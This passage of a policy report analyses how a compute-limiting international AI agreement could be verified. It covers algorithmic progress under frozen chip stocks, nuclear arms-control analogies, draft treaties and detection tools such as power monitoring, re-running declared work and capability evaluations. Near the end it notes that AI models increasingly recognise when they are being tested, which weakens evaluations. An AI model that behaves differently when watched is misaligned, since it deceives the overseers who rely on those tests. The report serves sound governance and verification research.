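These figures appear to be based on an earlier version of that paper, and the current version gives somewhat different multipliers. They are also projections from small models. The slower rate may still overestimate future progress, because nearly all of the 155× came from the switch to the Transformer, which a developer can make only once. 10¹⁸ FLOP is also tiny by current standards. A stock frozen at frontier scale would already have most of the Transformer's benefit at that scale, but would get no further benefit from growth.

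Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $T$ is training computation. If $T$ is fixed at 10, improving $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Even a perfect automated researcher could not raise capability above 100 without more chips.

Putting 3.5× a year into the fixed-experiment formula would count gains that came from larger training runs, which is a reason to lower the forecast. A starting rate of 1.9× a year would instead give a total gain of 2.9× after three years with $\beta = 1$, or 3.8× with $\beta = 0.5$.

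The same fact can also raise a forecast, because it makes past progress a less reliable guide. Developers under a chip limit would look harder for methods that get more out of the same computation, and nobody knows how many of those exist. A stock frozen at a very large size might also be able to run many undiscovered methods that earlier researchers could not have tested. On present evidence, the case for lowering the forecast is stronger because experiments support it, while the case for raising it depends on methods that nobody has found yet.

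### Measured and guessed parameters

The models look more precise than their inputs. Some parameters come from direct measurements, while others are little more than guesses.

| Parameter | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training computation on the time horizon | 0.454 | Fitted to two model families, partly from estimated horizons |
| Effect of methods on the Capabilities Index | 6.5 | Fitted to many models, but assumes that methods work equally well at every scale |
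| Growth of methods | 1.5× to 10× a year | Estimated from experiments and released models, disputed |
| Growth of staff | 1.6× to 3× a year | Headcounts, which include staff who do no research |
| $\lambda/\beta$, or $r$ | 0.5 to 2 | Estimated from past software, then adjusted by judgement |
| $\beta$ alone | 0.5 and 1 in the examples | Assumed |
| $\sigma$, substitution between researchers and chips | 2.58 or −0.10 | Estimated from poor data, with contradictory results |
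| Effect of AI on research effort | about 9% per index point | Rough calculation from a staff survey |
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers | unknown | No public data |

The parameters that matter most on a fixed chip stock, $\beta$ and $\sigma$, are among the least certain, while the best-measured ones describe how capability responds to effective compute. AI companies could measure $\sigma$ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computation, although Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Their answers would only be opinions, but managers know how often their teams wait for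 chips.

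## Past arms agreements that limited numbers, and draft agreements that would limit chips

No international agreement has yet capped AI chips, so the best record of how owners respond to a numerical limit comes from nuclear arms control. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and launch tubes in submarines) for five years.

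### A freeze on launchers

The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits for each side. The totals here are sums of its figures.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos on land, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum number of submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Total after all permitted replacements | 1,710 | 2,358 |

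Either side could add submarine launch tubes only if it dismantled the same number of older launchers. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and agreed not to interfere with the other's checks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). A satellite photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

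The agreement did not limit warheads, and it let both sides modernise their launchers within set dimensions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. By then, the United States was already fitting missiles with MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A new version of Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, would raise that force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without adding launchers, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), apparently US talking points in defence of the deal.

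So the Minuteman force improved by a factor of 1.9, which the launcher count did not reflect. If AI training methods improve by 3× a year, they would gain the same factor in about seven months.

Nobody had to hide this growth. The notes state openly that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so the freeze stopped only a Soviet build-up. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, also treats the US lead in warheads as compensation for the Soviet lead in launchers. A government may accept a limit on numbers partly because it expects to grow in some other way.

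The count also excluded bombers and the US nuclear forces based near the Soviet Union. It excluded mobile land-based missiles too, although the US delegation said it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's aims, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). A chip declaration that left out rented chips in foreign data centres would have a similar gap.

### Counting every missile of a tested type

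In November 1974, the two sides agreed on a framework for a second treaty, SALT II. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and at most 1,320 of these could be MIRV systems. Checking the MIRV limit required a way to tell which missiles had several warheads. A US paper from a year later, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed MIRV verification as unresolved.

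Under the 1979 SALT II treaty, if a side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried only one. Flight tests are visible from outside, so inspectors did not have to open any missiles. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, so the rule never became binding under it.

A similar rule for AI would assume that every owner uses the best known training methods. If the best method had a compute-equivalent gain of 3 since the agreement began, 10,000 declared chips would count as 30,000. The rule would overstate what a poorly run laboratory could do, just as SALT II overcounted missiles with a single warhead. It would also not account for secret methods, because a developer can test them inside an ordinary data centre without outsiders noticing.

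### A fuze that left the number of warheads unchanged

Even a perfect count of warheads can miss a large gain in what they can do. The 100-kiloton W76 is the most common warhead on US submarines. In 2017, it made up about 500 of the 890 warheads deployed there, according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead’s refurbishment enhance its military capabilities*. During a refurbishment programme, the United States gave the W76-1 version a new fuze, the device that controls when the warhead explodes.

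To destroy a hardened target such as a missile silo, a warhead has to explode very close to it. The earlier fuze set off the warhead at a height chosen before launch, so a warhead that flew slightly too far passed over the silo and exploded beyond it. The new fuze can adjust the height during flight, so a warhead that would land slightly too far away can explode while it is still above the silo and close enough to destroy it.

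*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimates that a new fuze on US submarine warheads roughly tripled the overall killing power of US ballistic missiles. It also reports that only about 20% of those warheads could destroy hardened targets a decade earlier, while all of them could by 2017. New START, the treaty then in force, limited the number of deployed warheads, which the fuze did not change.

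The public explanation for the programme was that it kept ageing warheads safe and reliable. Kristensen and colleagues wrote their article to dispute that description, and Physics Today treated it as an open question whether the programme added new military capability. The factor of three is the team's own calculation. Outsiders can't easily check any such figure, because it depends on missile accuracy and the strength of Russian silos, which governments keep secret.

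Specialists had noticed the change in the fuze years before it received wide attention in 2017, although the official numbers did not show it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* includes a December 2014 article by Postol in its list of earlier writings.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Both nuclear gains had physical limits. A missile can lift only so much weight, which restricts how many warheads it can carry, and a better fuze adds little once a warhead already destroys its target nearly every time. AI training methods have no such obvious limit.

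A published training method can also help every owner of chips, including those outside the agreement, whereas one country's new fuze doesn't help its rivals. And unlike missiles, chips can help to find the next improvement.

The agreements also differ in their aims. SALT I was about the balance between two countries that could already destroy each other, so a doubling of warheads did not create a new kind of danger. Many proposed AI agreements aim to keep everyone below some dangerous level of capability. A hidden gain that left the balance between two countries unchanged could still push both over that level.

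Violations may also be harder to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a recent plan for AI, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each side knows the other has this ability. A dangerous advance in AI may give no clear signal, and governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree.

### A draft that limits both chips and research

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft agreement on AI that takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at all mental tasks.

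Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have prohibited both. The country in the worked example could reach the limit in less than four days with its 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a threshold set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

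The draft also bans research that would lead to more capable general models or make the agreement harder to verify. It exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept that bans on research are normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computation alone would let capability keep rising through better methods.

Their first reason is the steady fall in the computation needed for a given capability, which they put at 3× a year. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. They also warn of sudden advances, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by 7.2×, about two years of normal progress. An advance of that size might come with little warning. Another of their worries is that someone could develop AI by an entirely different approach that needs far fewer chips.

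They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which makes a ban more practical than it first sounds. Monitored training runs could also be limited to approved methods. The draft has major drawbacks, and its authors list many of them, including the loss of useful AI, the loss of the US lead and new powers that governments could abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

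### How long the thresholds would last

Suppose that some dangerous capability requires a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement takes effect. With 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation, a legal, unmonitored group of 16 H100s would take nearly six years to do it:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5.7\ \text{years}$$

The same chips could do a run of 10²² FLOP in three weeks, and anything below that amount would need no approval. The protection would therefore be almost gone once better methods had cut the required computation 100-fold. If methods improve by a factor of $r$ each year, that takes

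$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

The last column gives the time until a single H100 can do what 16 could do at the start.

| Improvement per year | Basis | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 16 chips to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88× | Projection for small training runs of constant size | 7.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 3× | Usual historical estimate | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 16× | Median estimate of catch-up progress | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |

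The 16× rate is probably too high for this agreement, although it seems to fit the assumption that someone already knows how to produce the capability. The rate comes from a period when developers could distill ever larger models. The agreement would end that, and the research ban would slow progress further.

Small training runs may also benefit less than large ones from the same methods, as they did from the Transformer. If other methods follow this pattern at larger scales, shrinking a run from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would lose some of the gains that made the smaller run possible. Four years is a reasonable middle estimate without a research ban, but a single advance as large as the Transformer would shorten it by almost two years.

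Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last for decades. The required computation would stay above 10²² FLOP for 30 years only if methods improved by no more than about 17% a year. All the rates in the table are far higher, so the coalition would need either a very effective research ban or repeated cuts to the thresholds. The draft allows the thresholds to change, but they can't fall much further before they cover single chips.

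### Plan A: more chips, slower methods

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries restrict new training methods but let the amount of computation keep growing.

The two countries first locate the existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten) that the countries could find 98.5% of the chips. Total computation then grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly after that.

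Companies may still do research, but they have to publish it, and an international consortium bans the methods it considers too dangerous. Companies would have less reason to race for discoveries that rivals could copy at once.

The main argument for this approach is that a secret project can use any method that leaks, but it can't get chips that way. In a reply to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the author gives this as the reason the scenario deliberately expands computation. If a country hid 1.5% of the world's chips and could not get any more, a 100-fold increase in legal computation would cut its share to about 0.015%.

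Large amounts of computation may also make AI easier to supervise. A developer can get high capability from a very large model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one that reasons in numbers nobody can interpret.

Alexander adds that arms agreements don't last forever, so the parties should use the time well. START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Under Plan A, the countries would spend the 2030s using millions of AI systems, each at the level of the best human experts, to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

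The weakest part of the plan is its control over methods. In the discussion of the launch by the AI Futures Project, one commenter describes an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a training dataset. By the time regulators agree that it matters, companies in several countries have copied it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. A slowdown of that size would reduce growth from 3× a year to about 1.7× and extend the 4.2 years in the threshold example to 8.4.

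The consortium also lacks a procedure for deciding what to ban. At one point in the scenario, the US president and Xi Jinping settle a dispute over a new method by bargaining and threats. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments would hesitate to sign an agreement with so little structure. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated the point and preferred a loose arrangement, but would welcome a better proposal.

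### Idle computation if a deal collapses

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson criticizes the decision to let computation grow. He compares the extra chips to dry wood stacked around a fire. The rules keep most of them from being used for research that would improve AI, but if the deal collapsed, their owners could switch them to that research almost immediately.

On his reading of the scenario, total computation grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computation would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A collapse would then lead to an explosion

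$$5^2 = 25\ \text{times faster in 2033} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5^4 \approx 600\ \text{times faster in 2040}$$

What would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In the earlier models of research, a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in computation corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.7.

These figures are very sensitive to that estimate. In its list of further work, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenth of the computation would slow the explosion about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same factors apply to increases in computation, that interval implies an explosion 12 to 64 times faster in 2033 and 150 to about 4,100 times faster in 2040.

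A reader in the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed amount of time. More chips can't speed up an experiment that needs a week to give a result. This is a strong objection to the 2040 figure, because fitting a year of research into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay. It matters less for 2033, since even an explosion that took two months could be over before a government responded.

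Methods that were published but forbidden would add to the danger, because a country that broke the deal could use all of them immediately. Plan A tries to deter cheating by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones, and the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere.

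### Fewer chips, continued research

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and then raise capability slowly through better methods. This comes closest to a worldwide freeze on the chip stock. He leans towards starting this way because it is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips if better methods produced AI that nobody could supervise, whereas if they began with more chips and the inspections failed, they would have to destroy extremely valuable property.

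A frozen stock of chips would still become more dangerous over time, because a country that broke the deal could also use the better methods. But the danger would probably increase less than under Plan A. In the earlier models with fixed experiments, three years of progress improved methods by a factor of 4 to 7, whereas computation rises 100-fold under Plan A.

The main drawback is that methods could leak to secret projects. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work well only with a lot of computation, or only on the particular hardware of legal data centres. The small-model experiments suggest such methods exist, though developers may not be able to choose them on purpose. He concedes that relying on better methods could sooner produce models whose reasoning people can't read, and he is unsure which plan is safer overall.

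The AI Futures Project takes the criticism seriously. In its list of further work, it proposes a version of Plan A that mainly limits computation, which it says would be easier to enforce. It also suggests studying agreements that limit each country's stock of GPUs. One participant in the launch discussion thinks heavy limits on the chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years, even if research continued.

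Another participant would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, including the factories and their equipment. This commenter estimated that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, so the collapse of an agreement would not lead straight to a race. One of Plan A's authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would then matter much more. Such a project would have little influence in a world full of data centres, but without them it could improve its methods by a factor of 10 to 100 and eventually automate AI research.

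The commenter replied that most GPUs probably fail after about five years of use, and a secret project couldn't replace them. Data from Meta's Llama training suggest that at most 9% of chips fail each year. At that rate, 62,000 of the 100,000 chips would still work after five years. If methods improved at 3× a year at first and then slowed as in the earlier models, they would be 6.5 to 14 times better by then, and the project would have 4 to 9 times the effective compute it started with. If 90% of the chips had failed, it would have only 0.65 to 1.4 times its starting effective compute, which is almost no progress.

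## Evidence on detection: inspections, workload monitoring and model evaluations

A secret project can continue only while nobody finds its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes the search for hidden sites as the part of an agreement most likely to fail. Inspectors can track new chips from the few factories that make them and monitor chips at known sites. Existing chips that their owners have not declared are much harder to find.

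Sales records can show who owns most AI chips, but not all of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellite images help detect large sites. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though its sample included only four of those. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, the country's whole stock in the worked example. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

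The 10,000-chip limit comes from that analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. If the owner does try, even a site with 100,000 H100s might go unnoticed, although hiding one that large would be difficult.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that about half of the AI innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s. Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all, but he leaves a full analysis to others. He adds that testing an innovation at scale takes a larger cluster, which is easier to detect.

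Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms that could support a ban on AI research. Eight deal with secret projects, 12 with declared organisations, five with the use of declared chips, and three with keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated checks, such as software that reviews code.

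### What each instrument can register

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but need to find out what the owner does with them. The table compares the main instruments across the four channels of growth. The channel entries are inferences from how each instrument works, not test results.

| Instrument | Better chips | Better use of chips | Better training methods | Improved finished models | Status |
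|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inspection | Yes, if inspectors record the chip type | No | No | No | Could start now, with physical access |
| Power measurement | Partly | Partly | No | No | Measured on single GPUs |
| Workload classification | No | Only a shift from inference to training | No | Only if it involves training | Tested on up to eight GPUs, simulated for whole sites |
| Network taps | No | Partly | No | Partly | Proposed |
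| Re-running declared work | No | Yes | Only if inspectors also test the old method | Yes, if declared | Tested for inference, proposed for training |
| Code review | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Proposed for this purpose |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Established in other fields |
| Outside evaluation of models | Combined effect only | Combined effect only | Combined effect only | Combined effect only | Tests are routine, this use of them is proposed |

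Instruments that measure only chips, electricity or traffic cannot detect better training methods, which were the largest and least certain factor in the worked example. Yet most proposals concentrate on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and only three include re-running declared work. One of the eight, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines inspectors and monitoring devices with interviews and whistleblower protection.

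### Counting and identifying chips

Physical inspection needs little new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers in known places. The time a chip takes to reply limits how far it can be from the server. This method would require better protection for the secret key that identifies each chip.

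An inspector who records chip types as well as quantities would notice if an owner replaced GB200s with GB300s, which a total in H100-equivalents would not show. These records would not cover utilisation, number formats or training methods.

### Recognising training from outside

Training and inference produce different patterns in a chip's power draw, because only training updates the model's parameters. In a large training run, thousands of chips also pause their calculations at the same time to exchange results, typically about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls regularly.

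Researchers have tried several ways to use these differences. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 to record 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, memory use and power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded a GPU's supply current during permitted work, then looked for anything that differed from it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for an entire data centre.

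| Study | Hardware | Main result | Hardest disguised case | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Included in the accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training | 43–87% detected | 3.06% |
| Kimpson | One H200 | All 188 hidden training episodes detected, after a median of 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected | One in 8.8 hours |
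| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day | 1%, or 0.1% for the day-long test |

These are good results for early experiments, but none comes from a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the owner cannot alter the chip's readings. An external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to the hardware. A site meter is easier to install, but it identifies training only by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can cause a false alarm.

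False alarms become a problem when many GPUs are monitored. If each of 10,000 GPUs produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, inspectors would get about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by looking for alarms from many GPUs at once, since a large training run uses thousands. Training on a handful of chips would be harder to distinguish from false alarms.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that training took place. That would help enforce a ban on training, including undeclared post-training. But if training is legal, a run with a method three times as efficient could produce the same readings as last year's run.

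Measuring the amount of computation is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone give only a loose bound on the amount of covert computation, and that re-running the declared work tightens it.

Network traffic could give inspectors a more detailed record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a device that would record a timestamped hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. If questions arose later, the owner would have to show that the declared work produces traffic with the same hashes.

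### Re-running declared work

An inspector can also repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. These may differ slightly even if the declaration is honest, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, although its settings ruled out random choices.

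Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by giving the inspector the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, and the remaining differences are usually small. After only 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model running with 4-bit numbers from the declared version. The method covers inference but not training. It is one of the few direct checks on a switch to lower precision, which counting chips can't detect.

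Training is harder to repeat. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different parameters, so a whole run has no single correct result. But if the owner saves the model's state during training, an inspector can start from a saved state, use the same data and reproduce the next few steps, apart from small numerical differences.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how such checks could support an account of all chip time. The owner keeps a register of what every chip did, inspectors check a sample of the entries, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. The sampled work would have to be run in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets.

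The account of chip time has to be nearly complete. In a year, 10,000 H100s provide 87.6 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million for the main training of V3, so if 3% of the year's chip time were unexplained, a similar run could fit within it.

A successful re-run confirms that the owner did what it declared, but measuring $G$ would also require training models with the old method.

### Reading the code and asking people

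Code review is the most direct check on training methods. Scher suggests that an AI system screen all code, experiment logs and research documents at organisations likely to do forbidden research. It would report only possible breaches, such as a new training algorithm, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the system had received all the code and that nobody could mislead it.

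Scher also proposes reviewing every training run on large declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a method on a few chips, but the review could reveal the method if the group needed a declared cluster to apply it at scale. The review would not help if the group had a large secret cluster.

Improvements in data are harder to recognise than new algorithms, because inspectors would need a rule for what counts as an improvement. Scher mentions limits on AI-written data or on the subjects it covers, but thinks such rules are hard to write. If the Epoch AI essay is right that most past gains came from data, a review of algorithms alone would miss the larger source of gains.

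People who work on a project may know about all four channels. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They regard the last three as the closest to ready. It will probably remain possible to get around the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems.

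Other fields already use whistleblower rewards and inspections. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff, and member states can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has done so.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret. If each of them had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report from a project with $n$ people would be

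$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

If each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 10% for a project with 10 people, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. The 1% is an assumption, and a government could make the real chance much lower by choosing loyal staff. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear for this reason, while Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. Both could be right for projects of different sizes. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to report it.

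### Testing for unexplained gains

Outside evaluation measures the results of AI development instead of its inputs. Evaluators test an owner's models at regular intervals and compare the gain with a forecast of what the declared chips, training and methods should produce. If the models improve much faster than forecast, the owner may have used something it did not declare. Every channel can contribute to the score, so the score can reflect better training methods even if no one measures $G$. But evaluators can't tell from the score alone which channel produced the gain.

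Scher considers this method useful when inspectors have little insight into how an owner develops its models, but ranks it second to last in a rough order of priority for the 12 mechanisms aimed at declared organisations.

Evaluators can't test a model whose existence is secret. If an owner gives them a model before release, they need to know that it is the one the owner will use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Evaluators could then check that the code and parameters match those of the model in use, without seeing either. Existing chips may not be secure enough for this if the owner is a powerful state.

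Evaluators also have to use the same harness in every test. Otherwise, a jump like the one in ARC Prize's tests could look like rapid growth.

**The forecast.** The expected gain depends on how fast methods improve, which researchers dispute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 translates the published rates as follows:

| Improvement in methods per year | Expected gain with fixed training computation |
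|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.6 points |
| 3× | 7.1 points |
| 10× | 15 points |

An honest owner with a frozen chip stock could therefore plausibly gain from 3 to 15 points a year. A ban on research would lower the expected gain, but nobody knows by how much. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative. Evaluators could narrow the range by comparing several owners under the same rules, because a forecast error common to all of them would cancel out.

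**Test recognition.** AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher warns that the field lacks evaluation methods that remain reliable with such models, and that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The measured gain between two models would still be correct if recognition lowered every score by the same amount, but it could be far too low or too high if the effect varied from one model to the next.

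### How long an excess takes to stand out

Suppose the forecast for an owner is 3 index points a year, but its models really improve by 8. The excess grows by 5 points a year. Each test has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the errors are independent. The measured gain is the difference between two tests, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1\ \text{points}$$

For 95% confidence in a one-sided test, the excess has to be 1.645 times as large, or about 3.5 points. At 5 points a year, this takes

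$$\frac{3.5}{5} \approx 0.70\ \text{years} \approx 8\ \text{months}$$

By then, the unexplained gain is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much effective compute. A smaller breach would take longer to detect, with a delay of 21 months if the excess were 2 points a year instead of 5.

Even after eight months, the evaluators would have only a 50% chance of detecting the gain, because random error is as likely to lower the measurement as to raise it. They would have to wait about 17 months for a 95% chance. Averaging four independent tests at the start and four at the end would cut the eight months to four. Averaging would not remove errors common to all the tests, such as those caused by an unsuitable harness.

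So far, the example treats the forecast as exact. The next table gives the forecast rate a standard error of 3 points a year.

| Standard error of the forecast, points a year | Time until the excess stands out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months |
| 1 | 9 months |
| 2 | 11 months |
| 3 | 4.3 years |
| More than 3.04 | Never |

Errors in individual tests matter less the longer evaluators wait, but the effect of an error in the forecast rate grows over time. If that error is large enough, evaluators cannot reliably detect the excess however long they wait. The published rates of improvement span about 12 points a year, so a standard error of 3 points a year or more is realistic at present for an owner who is free to do research. With an error that large, evaluators could not reliably detect an excess of 5 points a year. The method would be more useful under a research ban that kept the expected gain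 low and fairly certain, or against a much larger excess.

A model's capabilities can clearly exceed the forecast even if its owner broke no rules. The owner may have found an unusually good method that the rules allow, bought better data or legally distilled another company's model, or the forecast may have been wrong. Scher therefore treats such a result only as a reason to investigate. Inspectors might then identify the cause by examining training records, repeating parts of the declared work and interviewing staff.

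### How much doubt to accept

Governments can use statistics to estimate how much doubt remains, but they still have to decide how much to tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision between 1958 and 1963, when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites.

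By early 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three. Better seismology could reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but the two governments would still have to weigh a few undetected tests against the presence of foreign inspectors, whom the Soviet government suspected of spying. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

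The argument came up again in 1999, when the US Senate rejected a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Opponents objected that small tests might go undetected. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would have little military value.

An agreement on AI would need a similar decision about confidence levels. With an exact forecast and the same test errors, the example gives these results:

| Confidence required | Time until the excess stands out | False alarms among 20 honest owners, each tested once a year |
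|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 months | 4 a year |
| 95% | 8 months | 1 a year |
| 99% | 12 months | 1 every 5 years |

A government that fears a dangerous model within months might choose a threshold of 80% and accept several investigations of honest owners each year, while one that worries more about inspectors learning its companies' secrets might insist on 99%. A low threshold is easier to accept if an alarm leads only to questions than if it leads directly to sanctions.
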